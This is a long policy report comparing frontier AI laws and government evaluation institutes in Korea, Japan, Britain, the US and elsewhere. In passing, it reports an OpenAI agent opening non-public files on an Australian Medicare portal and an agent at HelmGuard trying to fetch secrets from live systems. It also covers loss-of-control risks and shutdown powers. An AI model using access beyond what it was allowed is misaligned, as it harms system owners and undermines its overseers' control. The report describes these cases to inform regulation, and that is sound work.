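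High-impact AI is AI whose decisions could seriously affect people's safety or rights, in fields such as nuclear safety, drinking water, transport, healthcare and finance. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an operator's main duties are to have a plan to protect users, let people supervise the system and intervene, and document its safety measures. The operator must also try to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights before putting it into a product.

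The South Korean government counts only fully automated systems in this category, so a bank's AI would probably not qualify if staff approve each loan it recommends. In January 2026, the government said no service in the country qualified, although cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over might in future.

Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label its output. Deepfakes and other images, video or audio that people could mistake for real need a clear notice. For other content, an invisible label in the file's metadata is enough. Private and non-commercial users don't have to label output.

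The Act refers to frontier systems as "high-performance AI". Cooley reports that the science ministry set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same as California's threshold. Operators of systems above it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the government on how they do so.

The South Korean government said in January that it believed no model, domestic or foreign, met the criteria. Compute is only one of the technical indicators, according to The Korea Herald, so a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP could still fail to meet the criteria. The government made that statement before Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released Astra, so it is weak evidence about whether the newest models do.

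### Local representatives and fines

The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports that a foreign company must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions:

- global annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million);
- annual sales in South Korea of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million);
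- at least 1 million daily users in South Korea.

OpenAI and Google both qualified when the law took effect. A representative gives the ministry a contact inside the country, which matters most when a developer has Korean users but no Korean office.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), or 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won globally. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the government can fine a company that fails to tell users about its AI, fails to appoint a representative, or disobeys an order to stop or correct a breach. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if the ministry orders it to comply and it refuses.

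These fines are on hold for a grace period of at least one year, during which the government has said it will carry out no fact-finding investigations and impose no sanctions. Instead, it offers advice through a support desk that helps companies work out whether the law covers them. The earliest a company could be fined is 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions.

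### Too heavy or too weak?

Korean start-ups have complained that vague wording in key parts of the law will make companies too cautious, according to Mediafax's *Coreea de Sud adoptă primele legi cuprinzătoare din lume*. American critics raised similar objections before the law took effect. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, argues that the definitions are broad enough to catch ordinary tools and that the law should measure how well companies' systems perform instead of making companies file reports. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to narrow the draft decree's rules on transparency and high-impact AI.

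The ministry replied that it had consulted the industry and would keep revising its measures to reduce the burden. The grace period also addresses part of the complaint, because a start-up that misreads the law in its first year won't be fined. But Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, expect the ministry to still be writing notices and safety guidelines in 2027, so companies could face their first fines before they have all the detailed rules.

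Others think the law is too weak to matter. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, argued this about the draft decree in an opinion piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the science ministry, defended the Act as a starting point based on "the most basic level of global consensus". The government also says it kept the penalties light on purpose, because it wants companies to correct their mistakes and sees punishment as a last resort.

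For frontier AI, the critics who call the law weak have the better argument. The government said in January that no model counted as high-performance and no domestic service counted as high-impact. Only the labelling rules and the duty to appoint a representative therefore applied to anyone. The start-ups' complaint is still fair, because the labelling rules apply to companies of all sizes, and a small company has to pay for legal advice even to learn that the other duties do not apply to it.

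### Korean amendments after the models of 2026

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members of parliament proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The one most relevant to frontier models, introduced by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the government designate and manage high-risk models. Its sponsors argued that powerful new models had made threats to national security and public safety real, and that the Act had no adequate system for managing them. Depending on its final criteria, the bill could cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

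On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues proposed another bill, which covers AI agents, or systems that carry out tasks on their own. It would require companies to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. The bill predates the Hugging Face breach by a few weeks but addresses much the same danger. Other proposals would relax the Act. One would exempt simple edits, such as correcting the colours in a photograph, from labelling.

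On 6 November, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should normally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and should prefer clarifying current duties to creating more. The committee had counted 477 bills that mentioned AI since the current parliament opened in 2024 (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

The committee allowed two exceptions that could matter for frontier models. It would support quick legislation if misuse of AI endangered lives or basic rights and existing law could not deal with it. It also wants a separate law for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover. This may complicate Kim Sung-won's bill, which would use the Basic Act to protect national security.

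### Japan's law without penalties

Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, on the advice of an expert panel. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), the panel warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation and said legal rules should cover only what companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily. The act took full effect on 1 September 2025.

The Act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, headed by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. The headquarters has since created a council of about forty officials and a team of outside experts, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. This structure is meant to make ministries work from a common policy.

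That policy is the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. Law.asia reports that it came with a commitment to invest 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) of public money over five years. The cabinet revised the plan on 14 July 2026, partly in response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The new version calls for stronger cyber defences and a larger AI Safety Institute, Japan's evaluation institute, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. It also aims to keep Japan from depending too heavily on any one country or company.

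The headquarters published voluntary guidelines for AI developers and users on 19 December 2025, asking companies to take more care where the risk is greater (Clifford Chance, 2026).

Two articles of Japan's AI Act deal directly with companies. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government gathers information, analyses cases where improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and gives the companies guidance or advice. It may also publish relevant information, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The strongest pressure the Act puts on companies is therefore the risk of bad publicity.

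Suppose a chatbot helps users commit fraud. The government can ask the developer how this happened and recommend a fix. If the developer does not reply, officials can ask again or make the matter public, but under this law they cannot fine the company or order it to act.

Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) describes a draft reform in which the Japanese government acknowledges that some AI providers did not cooperate when it investigated them under the Act. The article does not name the companies or the cases, so outsiders cannot judge how often the power to investigate has worked.

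### Whether advice works on foreign developers

Supporters of the Act value its flexibility. Law.asia argues that it sets up the necessary institutions without fixing rules too early, and the government can revise guidelines much faster than parliament can amend a statute. Haggard and McKinney add that official guidance is influential because it comes with access to one of the world's largest technology markets.

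However, this pressure works best on companies that depend on good relations with Japanese ministries. A developer in California may care less, and its Japanese customers might object if the government tried to drive it out. In April 2026, a group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party called on the government to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests for reports. According to Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토…딥페이크·저작권 침해 대응 강화*, the group feared that Japan would get less information than the EU, which can punish companies for not answering. The group was worried mainly about deepfakes and foreign services that imitate Japanese anime and manga characters.

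By the autumn, the government was more concerned about cyberattacks and weapons. It set up a working group of seven lawyers, academics and business representatives to review the law. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the minutes of the group's first meeting on 28 October, which do not name the speakers. One view was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not in others. Members also questioned whether the government could ask for a report before any harm had occurred, since Article 16 assumes that someone's rights have already been violated.

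Not everyone in the group wanted broad new rules. Some warned that companies would become too cautious if they could not tell whether the law covered them. Others said that rules the government could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies. At its second meeting, the group heard from three Japanese companies and from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Japanese plan for penalties

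Japan's draft reform of 27 November 2026 would keep voluntary cooperation as the general rule but add legal duties for high-performance AI services that could cause widespread harm. Their providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests the government has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

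The draft does not yet specify exactly which services it would cover. Training compute may be one measure of performance, and a service would also need enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. The draft would cover foreign providers on the same terms.

To enforce the rules, the government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason. A provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order or a request for information. The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official text gives no figure.

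This is close to the Korean system, in which a company that breaches the safety duties is also fined only if it then ignores an order. If Nikkei's figure is right, though, Japan's maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's, which would still be small for OpenAI or Google. The greater change would be that providers could no longer lawfully refuse to answer the government's questions. Both the party group and the working group identified providers' current ability to refuse as the weakness.

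The draft does not fully settle how to enforce the rules against companies abroad. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Japan, and the government has not decided whether it needs the power to inspect companies' premises. It plans to hold a public consultation and submit a bill to the 2027 session of parliament.

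## Why do Britain and several other countries test models but have no frontier AI law?

Britain, Canada, Australia, Singapore and India all have public institutes that study or test advanced AI, but none has a law specifically for frontier developers. Those developers must still obey general laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. Beyond that, the five governments rely mostly on guidance and voluntary agreements. Britain has gone furthest towards changing this by adding a clause on AI agents to a cybersecurity bill.

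### Britain's existing regulators

The Conservative government set out Britain's approach in March 2023 in a white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office would deal with personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The principles had no legal force of their own, and the regulators got no new powers to enforce them.

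This approach suits products better than models. If a bank's AI assistant misleads customers, the Financial Conduct Authority can act against the bank. But no regulator is responsible for the underlying model, and none has a specific power to make its developer test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, but only once it understood the risks better.

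### The promised frontier bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning the election in July, it said in the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament, that it would seek to legislate. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would follow in 2025. The bill would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's evaluation institute, independent of government.

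The bill did not appear. By mid-2025 ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and they postponed it until the next parliamentary session. That session began in May 2026, but the government's AI update of 7 September still listed no frontier bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill.

Parliament has instead dealt with AI in bills on other subjects. In March 2026, the House of Lords voted 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for that risk, as de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. The government opposed this amendment and proposed its own, which the Lords also approved. It would let ministers change the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister,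 said the technology was changing so fast that "flexibility is essential". Baroness Kidron, who proposed the chatbot offence, replied that the government's amendment created powers without promising protection.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government took a similar approach to frontier AI in the autumn, using a bill it had designed for ordinary cybersecurity. Ministers introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) on 12 November 2025, and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

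The bill updates rules from 2018 for essential services such as energy, water and health. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Ministers deliberately kept it narrow. "We regulate only where we must," a minister told Parliament in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief.

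Members of both Houses tried to add stronger rules on AI. In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting the government shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency drills, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the plan, including Labour and Conservative members. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

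The government rejected Clement-Jones's amendment, arguing that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented the recent breaches, which he blames on badly configured test environments and weak monitoring. He is probably right about those breaches, but supporters want the power for cases where a dangerous system is still running when ministers learn of it.

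Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a new, single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors to the rules. The government resisted the idea of a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would itself amend the bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said the changes would help protect organisations from AI-powered attacks and "loss-of-control" risks, and would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses". The government's press release was more cautiously worded. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises it as saying that ministers would "explore" strengthening the bill and work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

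The government tabled its amendment a week later, and commentators disagree about how far it reaches. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes a much smaller government power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all, which is less than Narayan's speech seemed to promise.

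Even the government had trouble explaining the clause when MPs debated the bill in late November. Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident it would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Much will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that these rules will come later, along with a consultation with industry.

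The bill was still not law in early December. On 1 December, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, Downing Street said the government "will pass" the bill and would propose a further amendment. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The amendment would only commit the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services, so the rules might still not cover a similar attack on the department.

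### The position in the five countries

The table applies the four questions from the opening section to frontier developers in each country. It leaves out Britain's unfinished bill and general law such as data protection.

| Country | Who is covered? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Developers that agree to testing | Give AISI the access they have agreed to | AISI, by agreement | No legal penalty |
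| Canada | Companies that sign a 2023 code | Assess and reduce risks, test models and publish information about them | Mainly the companies themselves | No legal penalty |
| Australia | Organisations that choose to follow official guidance | Assign responsibility, manage risks, test systems and keep people in control | Mainly the organisations themselves | No legal penalty |
| Singapore | Organisations that choose to use the official frameworks | Test systems and explain the results | The organisations themselves or testers they hire | No legal penalty |
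| India | Companies that choose to follow official guidelines; online platforms and AI tools that produce synthetic media | Follow the guidelines voluntarily, but label synthetic media by law | The IT ministry, for labelling | A platform can lose its legal protection for what users post |

### Canada's failed bill

Canada came close to a binding law. In June 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have made companies assess "high-impact" systems and reduce the risks they posed. Fines for the worst offences would have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. That is a larger share of revenue than the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models.

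The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the bill covered them. It also gave much of the enforcement to an official in the industry department, which promotes the same companies. After ChatGPT appeared, the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems, but a parliamentary committee was still working on the bill when Parliament was suspended on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed along with all other unfinished bills.

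No equivalent act replaced it. Canada has had a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI since September 2023, and the Canadian developer Cohere was among the first to sign it. Canada set up a safety institute in November 2024. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on helping Canadian companies grow.

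### Australia and the Medicare incident

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The proposal also covered advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. While it consulted on whether to make the guardrails law, the government published them as a voluntary standard.

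Australia then decided against doing so. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the plan until officials had checked where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed that approach by relying on existing laws and regulators, and it promised an AI safety institute to advise them.

This choice came under pressure in 2026, when an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines opened non-public files on an Australian government Medicare portal. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had found no evidence of a wider compromise. A parliamentary inquiry followed.

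Australia's existing laws don't cover the incident well. The duty to report data breaches covers only personal information, so it probably did not apply here. The main hacking offences require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised, which is hard to show if an agent acted on its own. The 2024 guardrails would have required testing and human oversight, but it is uncertain whether they would have stopped this agent.

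The delay is a stronger argument for new rules. Neal Swaelens, head of the AI security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the incident took months to detect and disclose. A duty to report would speed up disclosure but not detection, so Swaelens also wants companies to monitor what their agents do as they run.

### Singapore and India

Singapore's government publishes frameworks and gives companies tools to follow them. It published a framework for generative AI in May 2024, covering subjects such as testing, security and incident reporting, and another for AI agents in January 2026. AI Verify, a toolkit it launched in 2022, lets a company check an AI system against a set of principles and produce a report for customers. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, does the same for large language models by running standard tests and helping people look for ways to make a model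 misbehave.

Unlike China's tests, these tools have no legal pass mark, so a company can get a poor result and release the model anyway. They do give customers a common way to compare products, which may be enough to influence a company that sells to banks or hospitals. They have less effect on a developer whose customers care more about performance. Singapore has passed binding rules for some specific harms, including a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

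India briefly tried something stricter. On 1 March 2024, the IT ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws already covered many of the risks. They recommended a group of senior officials to coordinate policy and a larger role for India's AI safety institute. In February 2026, the government tightened its rules on synthetic media. Platforms must label it, and they must remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. India's binding rules, like China's, deal with what people see online, but unlike China, India does not require an assessment before a chatbot launches.

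### Do the governments' reasons hold up?

Governments without a frontier law often point out that the main developers are abroad. Lord Hanson used this argument in March against the chatbot offences, which he said would not reach overseas companies. The argument is weaker for Britain than for Australia or Singapore, because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

Foreign ownership of AI developers has not stopped other governments from legislating either. The EU's duties apply to any provider that sells in its market, and South Korea makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Stuart Harvey, the head of the data company Datactics, wants Britain to do something similar and consider making transparency "a condition of operating here", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A developer may skip a small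 market to avoid the work. Meta withheld some of its models even from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But a limited duty to report incidents or publish a safety framework is unlikely to drive a developer away, especially if it already does the same in California or Europe.

Governments also fear losing investment. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks welcomed Narayan's focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". California still attracted huge AI investment in 2026, while its disclosure law, SB 53, was in force, which suggests that disclosure rules do not drive investors away. But much of that money would have gone to companies already based there whatever the law said, and California's experience is not evidence of what a licensing system would do.

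The case for waiting for better evidence before legislating was reasonable in 2023, when few people had seen a model cause serious harm on its own, but it has become much weaker since. According to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

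AISI called its own conclusion highly uncertain, so some doubt about the risks remains. But a government that waits for evidence needs a way to collect it, and voluntary reporting is a poor one. Miller says that at his own company, HelmGuard, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. No British rule required the company to tell anyone. A duty to report such near misses would give ministers better evidence without committing them to stricter rules.

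The effect of trade pressure from Washington is harder to assess because governments seldom admit to giving in to it. In 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies, and Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after he broke off trade talks over it. However, this pressure cannot explain the failure of Canada's AI bill, which lapsed two weeks before he took office. The EU has kept its rules for general-purpose models despite American objections, though its far larger market gives it more bargaining power than Britain or Canada.

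Britain has another reason to be cautious because AISI depends on American companies, and in practice on the White House, for early access to their models. A law could give AISI the right to test models before their release in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to hand over a model it had not yet offered there.

Supporters of legislation argue that requests are not enough. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November, said regulation had fallen behind the development of more powerful systems. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group Control AI, argued in May that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut down a dangerous system within its borders. Narayan has told developers not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks, but he has no specific power to stop them.

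Burnham has put international agreement first. When Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, he wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check developers' work, and AI serves the public and is kept from people who would misuse it. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

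Britain does not need to wait for international rules before acting on disclosure, incident reports and independent checks, although such rules would deal with foreign developers better than a British law could. This is because California and the EU already require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The Compact would also need the support of both the United States and China, because the G20 works by consensus.

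## What do government evaluation institutes do, and what powers do they have?

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in November 2023, the same month as the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Governments in Europe, Asia, Canada and Australia have since set up their own. Most of these institutes test models or study how to test them, and they depend on developers' cooperation. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model and fine its developer.

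The British institute, AISI, grew out of a taskforce on frontier models that the government announced in April 2023. Ministers wanted it to work like a start-up inside government, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It began with £100 million and recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers. A Google Public Policy Fellow writes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that these hires helped the institute win companies' trust.

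The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and relied on yearly funding from Congress. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind.

Some later governments built new institutes, while others gave the work to bodies they already had. Singapore used its Digital Trust Centre, set up in 2022. The European Commission used its AI Office, which it had created mainly to apply the AI Act. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the more recent countries to set up institutes.

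### Four different jobs

These bodies do four kinds of work that people often confuse. Suppose a government is worried that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon:

- Testing means finding out whether a particular model gives that help.
- Research on testing means working out how to measure the help reliably.
- Standard-setting means writing down a method that companies and other testers can share.
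- Enforcement means making a developer fix or withdraw a model that is too dangerous.

AISI mainly tests AI models and researches how to test them. It has tested more than 30 models, and in May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, with over 100 ready-made tests, according to hey.paris, a personal website that covers AI policy. Japan's institute has concentrated on how to design tests.

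The American centre also helps write voluntary standards. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The EU's AI Office helps turn the AI Act into detailed rules, enforces them, and can test models.

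An institute without enforcement powers can still lead a developer to change a model. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. But if OpenAI had refused, AISI could only have warned ministers or the public.

Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models. CEPA argues that government institutes have an advantage because they can use national security information that companies lack. This matters most for weapons, since a tester needs to know which details are dangerous, and governments keep many of those details secret.

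### The institutes compared

The table describes each body and what it can do. Many of the budgets are figures for initial funding that the Centre for Future Generations compiled in 2024, so they do not show current annual spending.

| Body | Host | Own legal basis | Budget | Technical staff | Access to unreleased models | Publishes test results | Power to compel or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
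| Britain (AISI) | Science and technology department | None | £100 million to start; about $60–80 million a year in 2026 | More than 30 in 2025 | Yes, by agreement | Yes | None |
| United States (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Unknown | Yes, by agreement | Very little since June 2026 | None |
| EU (AI Office) | European Commission | AI Act | €46.5 million to start | 40 on AI safety, before a 2026 expansion | Legal reach before release is disputed | No evaluation announced | Can demand access, order a recall and fine |
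| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| South Korea | State research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None | S$50 million to start, in 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Canada | Industry department | None | C$50 million over five years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
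| Australia | Industry department | None | A$29.9 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| India | IT ministry | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| China | Association of research bodies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

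The range for AISI comes from two comparisons with the American centre's $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in July that AISI had almost six times as much, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

Several of the other institutes draw on researchers at existing organisations. India's spreads its work across universities and other partners. France's brings together public bodies including the country's cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing organisations too, but a Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration rather than the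 association.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026. The job advertisements covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the spread of false information, which hey.paris describes as a broad remit for A$29.9 million. It also argues that Australia probably can't do much before release, because the leading developers are abroad and may launch their models elsewhere first. An institute could still study how foreign models behave on local systems, including cases that foreign institutes have little reason to examine, such as the OpenAI agent that opened files on a Medicare portal in 2026.

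### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also started a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI, for example to commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse.

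The change affected frontier testing less than one might expect from the new name. AISI kept its agreements with developers, continued to publish, and still works on loss of control, the subject of its November 2026 warning to the prime minister. The clearest loss was in work on bias and similar social harms, which no other British body tests for in frontier models.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence" in the United States

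The US institute got its first new name and a new mandate on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and said "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also said the centre would keep commercial AI secure.

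The new mandate required the centre to assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and to compare American models with those of rival countries. It limited work on national security to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gave the centre the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task gives the centre a reason to play down findings that would support foreign regulation.

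Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. hey.paris wrote that the Trump administration had "gutted" the institute. The new mandate supports Carvao's reading, but the centre kept testing. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new mandate.

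NIST's consortium of outside organisations working on AI also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. According to The National (2026), NIST said the group's expanded goals included innovation and adoption.

The centre's second renaming changed little except the vocabulary. President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, and apart from the new term, some passages repeat the Commerce Department's 2025 statement almost word for word. Despite the name, the centre still tests ordinary commercial models.

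### The American centre in 2026

The centre's budget has not grown with its work. It received $10 million for 2024–25, when it had agreements with two developers, and Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, when it had agreements with five.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, and the White House forced him out four days later. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director.

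In the same period, the administration restricted what the centre could publish. Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, soon after Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those officials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre continued to test models internally.

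Despite the halt, the centre has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese developer Z.ai released on 16 June, and in November it published the draft guidance on uplift. These don't help the public judge the newest American models, because one concerns a Chinese competitor and the other a method of testing. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports had stopped.

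The centre's findings also seem to have had little effect inside the government. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor part in the decisions to restrict Mythos and Fable and to delay GPT-5.6. Fall was briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff apparently tested the model days before it went offline. But the outcome depended mainly on a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

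### Reporting to the White House

In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

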